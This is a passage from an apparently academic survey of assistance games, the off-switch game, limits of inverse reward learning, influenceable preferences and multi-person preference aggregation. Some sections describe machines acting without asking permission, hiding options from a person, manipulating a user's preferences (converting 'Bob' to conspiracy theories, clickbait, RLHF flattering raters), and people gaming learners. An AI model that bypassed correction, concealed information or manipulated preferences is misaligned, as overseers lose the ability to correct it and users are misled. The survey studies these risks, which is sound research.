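| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the machine always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. They should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average result is 1.

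The pair can do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of strategies. So half the time the machine acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and the machine shares the person's goal and has no false beliefs.

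"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" proves that if the person knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always defer without loss. If the machine knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, the machine can defer less when the person knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the machine asks about both kinds of code if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but about only one kind if the person knows the full number. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33 with the full number, although the person makes fewer of the decisions.

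This happens because the person also learns something from being asked. In the first example, the machine asks only about modern code, so a person who is asked knows the code is modern. With that knowledge, a different way of dividing up the decisions can become best.

Letting the machine report which code it has would solve the first example. The person would then know everything and could make every decision, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can reduce deference. In some games, giving the machine one more possible message changes its best strategy from always asking to almost never asking.

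By definition, these strategies give the person the highest expected payoff, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function may not capture everything the person wants. An observer also can't easily tell whether a machine doesn't ask because it has more information or because its model is wrong.

### Assistants that hide information

A person can also lose the ability to correct a machine that controls what they see. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether a machine that shares the person's goal would ever hide information. They call an action interfering if another action would have the same effects on the world but give the person more information.

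In their example, the person lists the available versions of a piece of software and installs one. Only some versions are compatible with the rest of the system, and only the machine knows which. It can't send the person a message, but it can remove versions from the list. The machine's best strategy is to remove every incompatible version. If two of six versions are compatible, a person who picks at random succeeds a third of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

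Whether this deprives the person of information depends on what they know about the machine. Someone who doesn't know why versions are missing loses information about what is available, while someone who knows the machine's strategy learns which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal pair never needs a strategy that leaves the person less informed in the second sense. They also prove that the machine doesn't need to hide anything if it can freely tell the person what it knows. They caution that, in practice, messages take time to read and people may not understand them.

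A person's limitations can also give the machine a reason to interfere. If the person always picks the option with the best immediate reward, without trying to inform the machine, the machine may learn more by misrepresenting the options. For example, it could present two similar computers as different types to find out which type the person prefers. This incentive disappears if the person can tell the machine their preferences.

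The other reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person chooses between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so that the better one is worth 4 on average. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 1, they get an average of 3.86 after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary. The manual lowers the average because it sometimes shows that the difference is small, which makes the person more likely to choose the worse setting.

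Someone deciding whether to switch a machine off may be relying on a list or summary that the machine has edited. A machine with a wrong model of the person would edit it badly while calculating that the edits helped. This could mislead the person, even though none of these machines has goals of its own that misleading them would serve.

### Options the person cannot compare

The original off-switch game takes the machine's uncertainty as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, derive it from what the person has told the machine. In their example, the person sends the machine comparisons between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The machine uses these comparisons to form a probability distribution over the person's tastes. It then chooses whether to make a new recipe, keep the person's usual one, or ask the person.

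The main results match the earlier ones. Asking is always optimal if the person is rational and the machine is uncertain, and never optimal if the person makes random errors and the machine is certain. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 cases in which the machine received 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never asked, while machines that kept a probability distribution, even an approximate one, sometimes did. A machine that relied on a standard RLHF reward model would have no such reason to ask.

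Benavoli and colleagues also consider a penalty for asking. If there is any penalty, a machine that is certain never asks, even if the person is a perfect judge. An uncertain machine asks only if the expected gain from the answer is greater than the penalty. When the machine is 95% sure about the papers, asking a perfect judge raises the expected value from 9 to 9.5, so the machine won't ask if the penalty is more than 0.5. They advise people who want to keep the off switch not to penalise the machine for communicating.

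Benavoli and colleagues' main extension is to people who can't rank all their options. Suppose a new risotto tastes better than the usual one but is less healthy, and the person has no fixed rate for trading taste against health. Benavoli and colleagues score each recipe separately on each concern. One option then beats another only if it is better overall whatever weight each concern gets. In a second version of the rule, it beats the other only if the other isn't the best by any single score.

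The guarantee for a rational person and an uncertain machine is now weaker. Asking is never worse than the alternatives by this standard, but making the new recipe at once may be no worse than asking, and the theory doesn't determine which the machine will choose. Benavoli and colleagues expect machines to ask more often in such cases, because several scores are harder to learn than one, but they haven't proved it. If the machine does ask, the person may be unable to say which risotto they prefer, and the machine would then need another rule for deciding what to do.

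## Does a person have one fixed reward function to infer?

Someone who can't decide between two risottos may have no hidden preference for a machine to find. IRL and CIRL assume that a preference always exists and that a fixed set of reward parameters, theta, describes it. If no theta describes the person, more data can make the machine more confident in a wrong estimate.

### Goals that a sum of rewards can't express

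A return is a sum of separate scores for each step, so it can't express some ordinary goals. Suppose a parent has ten free evenings and spends each with one of two children. The parent wants the child who gets less time to get as much as possible, so the best plan is five evenings each. Let an evening with the older child be worth w1 and one with the younger child w2, and ignore discounting.

| Plan | Return |
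|---|---|
| Five evenings with each child | 5·w1 + 5·w2 |
| Ten with the older child | 10·w1 |
| Ten with the younger child | 10·w2 |

Five evenings with each child are worth exactly the average of ten with one and ten with the other, so no weights can make the even split better than both one-sided plans. An IRL algorithm that sees the parent choose each child half the time will infer equal weights. A machine planning with those weights would rate ten evenings with the same child as highly as five with each.

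*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this. If a person has several objectives, a single reward function can reproduce their ranking of all policies only if they rank policies by a fixed weighted sum of those objectives. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes the parent's concern for whichever child has less. It also excludes strict priorities, such as never giving up any safety for comfort, and thresholds, such as earning enough to live on and then maximising free time.

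Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Someone may prefer a guaranteed 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. If they value a total by its square root and start from zero, the guaranteed 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But if they have already collected 100, the gamble scores 10.27 and the guaranteed 5 scores 10.25, so they gamble. Their choice depends on what they have accumulated, which isn't included in a reward for the present step.

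Skalse and Abate's last class of goals concerns what remains possible, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer can capture this goal in any one environment by penalising the states with no way back, but no single reward function captures it in every environment.

These theorems set a demanding standard by requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. A suitable reward does exist if it only has to make one policy optimal and that policy always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate want the whole ranking because a machine in a complex environment usually can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

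A designer can also include more of the past in the state. If the state records how many evenings each child has had, a reward on the last evening can favour an even split. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that this takes careful engineering, since the state must include everything in the past that matters to the person, such as promises they have made.

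### Options that no number can rank

A reward function still gives every option a number, however much the state includes. Suppose a person is choosing between a career in music and one in law, and neither seems better. Then the music job offers slightly higher pay. The person prefers the better-paid music job to the original one but still can't choose between it and law.

No set of numbers fits these preferences. If neither original career is better, music and law must have the same value. The better-paid music job is worth more than the original one, so it would also have to be worth more than law, and the person should now take it. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) uses this small-improvement test to distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. Wang's example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother.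 Wang argues that the choice would have remained hard even if the student had known exactly what each option would achieve.

An IRL algorithm would still fit numbers to such choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look error-prone to the machine, because they may choose differently each time. Suppose the person picks law half the time when the alternative is either music job, but picks the better-paid music job over the original one 95% of the time. The table shows the best fit under Boltzmann rationality if each choice appears equally often in the data.

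| Choice | Person's actual rate | Rate under the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paid music over law | 50% | 66% |
| Law over original music | 50% | 66% |
| Better-paid music over original music | 95% | 79% |

The machine infers that the person prefers the better-paid music job to law, and law to the original music job. It also underestimates how reliably they choose higher pay. More data of the same kind would only make it more certain of this ranking. As the off-switch game showed, a machine that is certain what a person wants and models them as making mistakes has little reason to let them decide. A person who tossed a coin once and then kept to the result would mislead it further, because their choices would look like a strong preference.

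Some philosophers think that one career is better in such cases and the person doesn't know which. Wang calls this a minority view. The view is consistent with a fixed theta, but not with CIRL's assumption that the person knows theta. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments that found people's preferences to be incomplete.

Listing every option that is best in some respect doesn't identify hard choices either. Such a list, called a Pareto front, would include both careers. But it would also include both options in Wang's example of an easy choice, preventing the Holocaust or having a piece of cake, because each is better than the other in some respect.

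### Learning several values and their weights

A richer model can represent a person's values separately. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this in two steps. The machine first learns what each value, such as sustainability, means in practice by inferring a reward function from experts' comparisons of how well examples serve that value. It then uses IRL to infer from a person's choices how much weight they give each value.

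In their example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although it is worse on the value they care about more. A machine given only the driver's ranking of the values would have predicted the opposite.

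Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. In a firefighting task with two values, the inferred weights were within 0.002 of the true weights. On a map based on Shanghai's roads, the method reproduced the drivers' routes but often got their weights wrong. One driver's true weights were 0% for sustainability, about 33% for comfort and about 67% for efficiency, but the method inferred about 15%, 40% and 45%. Driving on fast roads also tends to use less fuel, so different weights can explain the same trips. The inferred weights still predicted 95% of that driver's preferences between random pairs of routes. But if the driver bought an electric car, speed and low energy use might no longer go together, and the wrong weights could predict the driver's preferences much less accurately.

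The simulated people chose perfectly and combined their values in a weighted sum. The method also assumes that everyone understands each value the same way, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tested it on real data from sequential decisions. They suggest letting the weights depend on context, so that someone could favour efficiency in general but sustainability in crowded areas. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns several sets of weights, one for each cluster of people with similar preferences.

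A range of weights can represent the choice between music and law, which fixed weights can't because they still rank every option. In the route example, the motorway is better if efficiency has less than 73% of the total weight, so someone who considers any share between 60% and 80% reasonable has no settled preference. If the city route improves by 0.05 on efficiency, the threshold falls to 70%, which is also within their range, so they still have no settled preference.

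But the machine still has to take one of the roads. Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that keeping several objectives only postpones the problem, because when the machine acts, it must apply some weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask the person. An arbitrary choice seems fine for a route, but for a career the machine could explain the options and leave the decision to the person. That is a reasonable way to help, but it doesn't follow from maximising a reward.

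### Preferences that form during the choice

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. They propose a three-stage model in which a person evaluates each option by several standards, works out how to trade these off in the present situation, and then decides. The trade-off may leave some options unranked. Someone choosing a career might judge each job on pay, interest and distance from their parents, and only then consider how much living nearby matters to them.

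A machine could try to infer these stages instead of a finished ranking, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that decisions alone may reveal too little about them. If people work out their preferences when someone asks, the machine's questions can affect which preferences they arrive at. If the machine asks whether the person would miss their parents, they may give that more weight than if it had asked about pay. An assistance game, however, treats the answer as evidence about a theta that existed before the question.

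Some changes in preference fit the standard account. A person who discovers that they prefer thrillers may have had the same theta all along, and a machine can aim at what they would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It doesn't cover people who deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to bad conditions, because their later preferences need not be better informed than their earlier ones.

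### Preferences the machine can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that nothing the machine does can alter theta. In their model, the dynamic reward MDP, theta changes along with the state:

T(s′, theta′ | s, theta, a)

This is the chance of moving to state s′ and reward parameters theta′ after the machine takes action a. Theta includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine always has the current value of theta and an accurate model of how its actions will change it. The machine still needs a rule for which theta to use when evaluating each step.

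In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown them at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob. If the machine scores each step by Bob's preferences at that time, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. The original Bob wants never to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants to keep seeing it, even if he later stops believing it.

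Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The machine converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | The machine converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the machine keeps him one |
| The person's as it would have developed without the machine | The machine can't help them develop better values, and may still influence them badly |
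| The person's at each moment, if the machine doesn't change how it develops | Often the machine can only do nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | The machine may use clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the machine may still push the person away from it |
| Every version the person could become, all of which must do at least as well as if the machine did nothing | Often the machine can only do nothing |

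A machine that optimizes for a person's initial preferences can even turn the person against those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine serving his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

These objectives resemble existing training methods. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time are closest to using the person's judgement at each moment. Standard RLHF is closer to using their judgement at the end, since raters compare finished answers, so training can reward a model for flattering or persuading the raters. Shortening the machine's planning horizon prevents some slow forms of influence but not clickbait, which gets clicks immediately.

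The mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable. The numbers for Bob could also describe a beginner who hates piano practice and later loves it, and many people would welcome that influence. A designer could let people's reward functions cover changes to their own values, but the two versions of Bob disagree about those changes too.

The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Russell co-wrote the paper, which credits him with already recognising in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a machine could make people's future preferences easier to satisfy. Defenders of assistance games therefore don't need to claim that theta is fixed, but they need a rule for whose judgement counts when it changes.

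### Whether to serve preferences at all

Even a stable and complete set of preferences might be the wrong thing for a helper to serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which combines four theses:

1. People act approximately to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
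3. A machine aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. A machine aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

Against the second thesis, they argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid exploitation. The usual argument for complete preferences is that an agent without them could accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. But the agent can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

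In place of the third thesis, they propose aligning a machine with standards for its role, which for a general-purpose assistant are the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the person wants, and when options are incomparable, it would help them understand the choice without pretending that one is best. It would let their values develop without manipulating them, and it might refuse to help them harm someone else. If the person asked it to keep them away from cake and a week later asked it to order some, it would need a standard for handling people who change their minds, but it would not have to decide which request revealed the true theta.

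Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much of RLHF already works this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward learning for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are generally willing to trade their values off against each other. An assistant would still have to learn each person's preferences, so methods like IRL would remain useful, but those preferences would only partly determine its behaviour.

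This proposal answers the question of authority by asking people to agree on standards, and those standards would need to settle the cases that the formal objectives could not. For example, "Don't manipulate" would need to distinguish teaching Bob the piano from converting him to a conspiracy theory. A machine trained on people's judgements of good assistance could also learn to seek the judges' approval, as it could with any other grader.

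Spizzirri doubts that any fixed target, whether preferences or written principles, would be enough, for three reasons. Behaviour doesn't determine what ought to happen, values such as liberty and equality share no common scale, and a widely used machine changes the world its specification was written for. For example, a machine might learn that consent means explicit approval. Once people have grown attached to the machine, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, so the old definition no longer protects them.

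According to Spizzirri, the known remedies undermine one another. More data on behaviour captures conflicts between values without resolving them, and keeping several objectives doesn't help if their meanings change. The problem arises when a specification stops responding to the process it governs, and regular retraining doesn't solve this because it only replaces one fixed specification with another.

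Spizzirri considers assistance games an improvement because the machine defers to correction. But the machine still assumes that the person has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. In the career example, this assumption leads it to become confident in the nearest available theta even though none is right.

The case for the alternative is weaker. Spizzirri proposes machines whose values develop through continuing interaction with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build them. He also doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail. With no fixed target, people would need some other way to tell whether a machine's values were developing well. A less drastic response is to have the machine consider that a person may have no preference between some options, or may weigh considerations differently in different contexts, though the designer would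 have to think of each possibility in advance.

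## What does the one-person case leave unsolved for many people?

Most machines affect more than one person. Some ambiguities that don't matter in the one-person case then determine the outcome. The people also no longer share one goal with the machine, so they may gain by misleading it.

### Pizza or sushi

Suppose a machine has to order one dinner for Ann and Ben. Ann gains 1 from pizza and nothing from sushi, while Ben gains 1 from sushi and nothing from pizza, so the two meals are equally good for the pair. The machine has watched each of them order alone many times. Both are Boltzmann-rational, but Ben chooses more consistently. Ann has a beta of 1 and picks pizza 73% of the time, while Ben has a beta of 3 and picks sushi 95% of the time.

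The machine doesn't know either person's beta and assumes 1 for both. The log-odds of their choices are 1 and 3, so it infers that Ann gains 1 from pizza and Ben gains 3 from sushi. Ben's inferred reward is larger because he chooses more consistently, not because he cares more. The machine adds up the inferred rewards for each food and orders sushi every night because its total is higher.

Watching more dinners wouldn't help, because choices identify only the product of beta and the scale of the rewards, as Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. If we multiply someone's rewards by k and divide their beta by k, every choice probability stays the same, since (beta/k) × (k × R) = beta × R. Each row of this table predicts exactly the choices the machine saw.

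| Ann's gain from pizza | Ann's beta | Ben's gain from sushi | Ben's beta | Better meal for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Sushi |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Neither |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Pizza |

Rescaling one person's values doesn't change their best choices or trade-offs, so if Ben eats alone, he should get sushi whether it is worth 1 or 3 to him. Researchers who model choices therefore usually judge their estimates by the ratios between them, as *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) notes. But to choose for two people, the machine needs the ratio between Ann's scale and Ben's, and their separate choices give no evidence about it.

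Differences in consistency do little harm when everyone has the same reward function. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) considers a machine that learns one set of utilities from several teachers and can choose whom to ask. In one example, three professors with betas of 0, 0.01 and 50 judge the relevance of research papers. The machine should ask the third, whose high beta makes the answers more reliable. But in the dinner example, the same calculation gives Ben's wishes extra weight because he is reliable.

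### Setting a common scale

The usual argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it, the theorem assumes that individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between options whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. The theorem supports adding utilities, but it doesn't provide a way for a machine to put Ann's and Ben's utilities on the same scale.

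One solution is to assume that everyone has the same beta. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) does this, and also assumes that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Someone who cares more will then choose more consistently, so a machine could use the noise in many comparisons from each person to recover how much each of them cares. In the dinner example, it would have to infer that Ben cares three times as much as Ann.

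Even if this assumption is true, one comparison per person isn't enough. Suppose beta is 5 for everyone, 46% of diners gain 1 from pizza, and the other 54% gain 0.5 from sushi. If each of them chooses once, the two meals come out about even, although pizza is worth 0.46 on average and sushi only 0.27. The choices would also come out even if half the diners gained 1 from pizza and half gained 1 from sushi. Gölz and colleagues prove that with such data, no method can guarantee more than this share of the best possible average utility:

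(2/beta) × (1 − exp(−beta)) / (1 + exp(−beta))

The share is 92% for a beta of 1, 39% for a beta of 5 and 20% for a beta of 10. The worst case gets worse as people choose more consistently (a higher beta), because their choices then show which option they prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, reduce this loss when a machine knows which groups people belong to and can serve each group differently. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the machine is free to choose it, the loss for that group approaches zero. Their theory still assumes a common beta. They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the rescaled ratings as utilities. This assumes that the same rating means the same gain for everyone.

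Another solution is to score each person's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) shows that this separates the scale of utility from a person's sensitivity to it, but describes the choice of endpoints as a convention. This scoring would make Ann and Ben count equally, even if sushi made Ann ill and Ben could barely taste the difference.

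A designer could also measure everyone's preferences in a common unit such as money. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) explains that a modeler can fix the weight of one attribute, such as price, and estimate the scale of the choices instead. If Ann would pay $4 extra for pizza and Ben would pay $4 extra for sushi, their preferences count as equally strong, however consistently each of them chooses. But if Ann has much less money than Ben, her $4 probably represents a larger gain.

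According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating a person's beta requires a calibration task in which the reward is already known. The machine could watch Ann and Ben play a game for points, but it would have to assume that a point matters equally to both and that they choose dinner as consistently as they play.

### Several people in an assistance game

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a machine that serves N people. Each person has a private reward function, Ri. The machine tries to maximise a social welfare function W(R1, …, RN), such as the sum of the rewards or the reward of the worst-off person, while each person tries to maximise their own reward. The paper focuses on a version in which every person gives a demonstration before the machine acts.

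Even honest demonstrations on an agreed scale may not be enough. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three options.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If both are perfectly rational, Ann always picks A and Ben always picks C, so the machine never sees anyone choose B, which is best for the pair. They would make the same choices if A were worth 0.9 to Ann, C were worth 0.9 to Ben and B were worth only 0.1 to each.

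An earlier paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), compares the one-person case with the many-person case. They assume that each person's rewards add up to 1, which fixes their scale in advance. The machine watches for a while and then commits to one option. With a single perfectly rational person, it has zero regret, because it only has to copy that person's favourite. With several people, its regret can grow in proportion to the time it spends acting, because knowing everyone's favourite isn't enough to find the best option for the group.

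### Reasons to exaggerate

Suppose the machine controls the heating, and each person shows it how many hours a day they want. Ann wants 4 and Ben wants 8. If the machine matches the average of the demonstrations, as maximum entropy IRL does with pooled data, it will heat the flat for 6 hours. But if Ben knows what Ann will show, he can show 12 hours (2 × 8 − 4), and the average becomes the 8 hours he wants.

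Ann can exaggerate too, but she can't show less than 0 hours. Ben's best reply to 0 is to show 16, which makes the average 8 again. Ben wins because he has more room to exaggerate than Ann. In the one-person game, someone might also demonstrate something other than their favourite, but only to inform the machine, whereas Ben does it to mislead the machine.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that a person can efficiently compute the best misleading demonstration when the machine uses maximum entropy IRL with linear features, so computational difficulty does not prevent this kind of manipulation. Whether misleading the machine benefits the person depends on what the other people value. In a small grid with three features, they gave one simulated person the weights 0.9, 1 and 0. Honesty was this person's best strategy when the other person cared only about the first feature, but not when the other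 person cared only about the third.

A better inference algorithm can't remove the incentive in general. In 1978, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about procedures that turn several people's moves into an outcome, possibly with some randomness. Fickinger and colleagues point out that learning from demonstrations is such a procedure. Ideally, everyone would have a demonstration that is best for them whatever the others show, so nobody would need to anticipate the others' strategies. Roughly, the theorem implies that a procedure achieves this only if it is a random mixture of procedures that each let one person alone determine the result or allow only two outcomes.

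The same problem affects RLHF. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest rater can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly by exaggerating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. The paper also proves that any method that always makes honesty each rater's best strategy can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of raters.

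Their partial solution is to estimate each rater's theta separately and take the median of each parameter. If a third flatmate wants 6 hours of heating, the median is 6, and it stays there however many hours Ben shows. The method also plans cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method leaves raters only a small incentive to lie if there is enough varied data and the machine can adjust each feature independently. With more raters and more data, its result approaches the best possible average welfare.

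### Making exaggeration costly

Ben would be less willing to show 16 hours of heating if he had to sit through them. Fickinger and colleagues use this idea to get around Gibbard's theorem. They have people do real work as their demonstration, so that each person tries to maximise

c × Ri(their own work) + Ri(what the machine then does)

Here c is the weight of the work relative to the machine's later actions. In a single choice where every reward is a whole number from 0 to 10, someone who doesn't choose their favourite loses at least c × 1. The most they could gain by influencing the machine is 10, so no one gains by lying if c is greater than 10. The theorem no longer applies because people now care about their moves as well as the outcome. The researchers call such an arrangement "collegial".

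If rewards don't have to be whole numbers, c must be greater than the largest possible reward divided by the smallest gap between anyone's favourite and their next-best option. If someone's favourite is only 0.1 better, c has to be above 100. A smaller c still helps: with three people voting on three options, raising c from 0 to 1 reduces the share of possible reward functions that give a person a reason to vote strategically from a third to a ninth.

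Fickinger and colleagues use Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, to illustrate the danger of learning from demonstrations that people can give without consequences. In less than a day, pranksters taught Tay to make racist comments. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where they would have faced consequences for such posts.

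The condition on c is harder to meet when a machine does most of the work, because people then gain less from their own actions and more from influencing the machine. People who choose honestly also reveal only their favourites, so the machine still wouldn't discover option B. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the machine let people choose in turn, but reward each person only once for each option. Once Ann has been rewarded for A, she has a reason to choose B. The machine gives higher scores to options that people choose earlier. It then picks an option at random, sometimes weighting the options by score and sometimes giving each an equal chance.

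With M options, the best possible welfare is at most on the order of √(M log M) times what this procedure achieves. This bound limits how fast the loss grows with M, but the procedure can still do poorly when M is small. In the three-option example, B is everyone's second choice and nearly as good as their favourites, but the procedure picks it only about 30% of the time because the machine learns only the order of people's preferences.

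### Teachers who mostly agree

Inference is easier if people's rewards are variations on a common one. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia assume in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* that each teacher's reward weights equal a shared set of weights plus random noise. Each teacher acts perfectly on their own weights, and the machine tries to do well by the shared ones. It doesn't have to compare Ann's gains with Ben's, because it treats the differences between their weights as noise.

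Under this assumption, existing algorithms work fairly well. A machine that matches the teachers' average feature totals, as the algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Ziebart and colleagues do, performs about as well as one that copies a randomly chosen teacher. The guarantee may require many teachers. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 319,000 teachers, although this is a worst-case figure. If the noise is normally distributed, copying a random teacher falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to the number of features times the noise's standard deviation.

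Adding more teachers doesn't remove this shortfall. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a task with three actions in which noise makes each action the favourite of exactly a third of the teachers. Two sets of shared weights with different best actions produce this same split, so the machine can't tell which action is best even with unlimited data. No algorithm can guarantee a better result than copying a random teacher.

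The researchers defend their assumption with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share its grammar but make mistakes, and people may similarly share moral rules but apply them imperfectly. This could hold for some basic rules, but it doesn't fit Ann and Ben, who simply like different food. Standard RLHF makes a similar assumption when it pools raters. It treats their disagreements as noise around a common truth, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains. The assumption also doesn't protect against dishonest teachers, because exaggeration works on the same feature-matching algorithms.

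### Who counts as a principal?

All these methods start with a list of the people whose rewards the machine should infer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that this list of principals depends on the context. A principal could be the company that built a system, the person using it or someone its decisions affect. A system can be well aligned with one of them and badly misaligned with another, so in LaCroix's view alignment is always relative to particular principals and a matter of degree.

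A machine may affect people it doesn't observe, which limits what it can learn about their values. Suppose the cleaning machine's vacuuming also disturbs a neighbour downstairs. The machine never sees the neighbour use it or shut a study door, so it has no evidence of how much they mind. It could infer the reward of everyone in the flat perfectly and still vacuum at the worst time for the neighbour. LaCroix describes a more serious case in predictive policing, where the communities that the system affects most have the least opportunity to correct it.

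LaCroix concludes that it is a mistake to talk of "solving" alignment, and that institutions have to keep managing conflicts between principals. The one-person problem is still meaningful, because once someone has chosen the principal, a machine can infer that person's reward well or badly. But an assistance game can't choose the principal, because its designer has to specify the players before the machine can learn anything about them.
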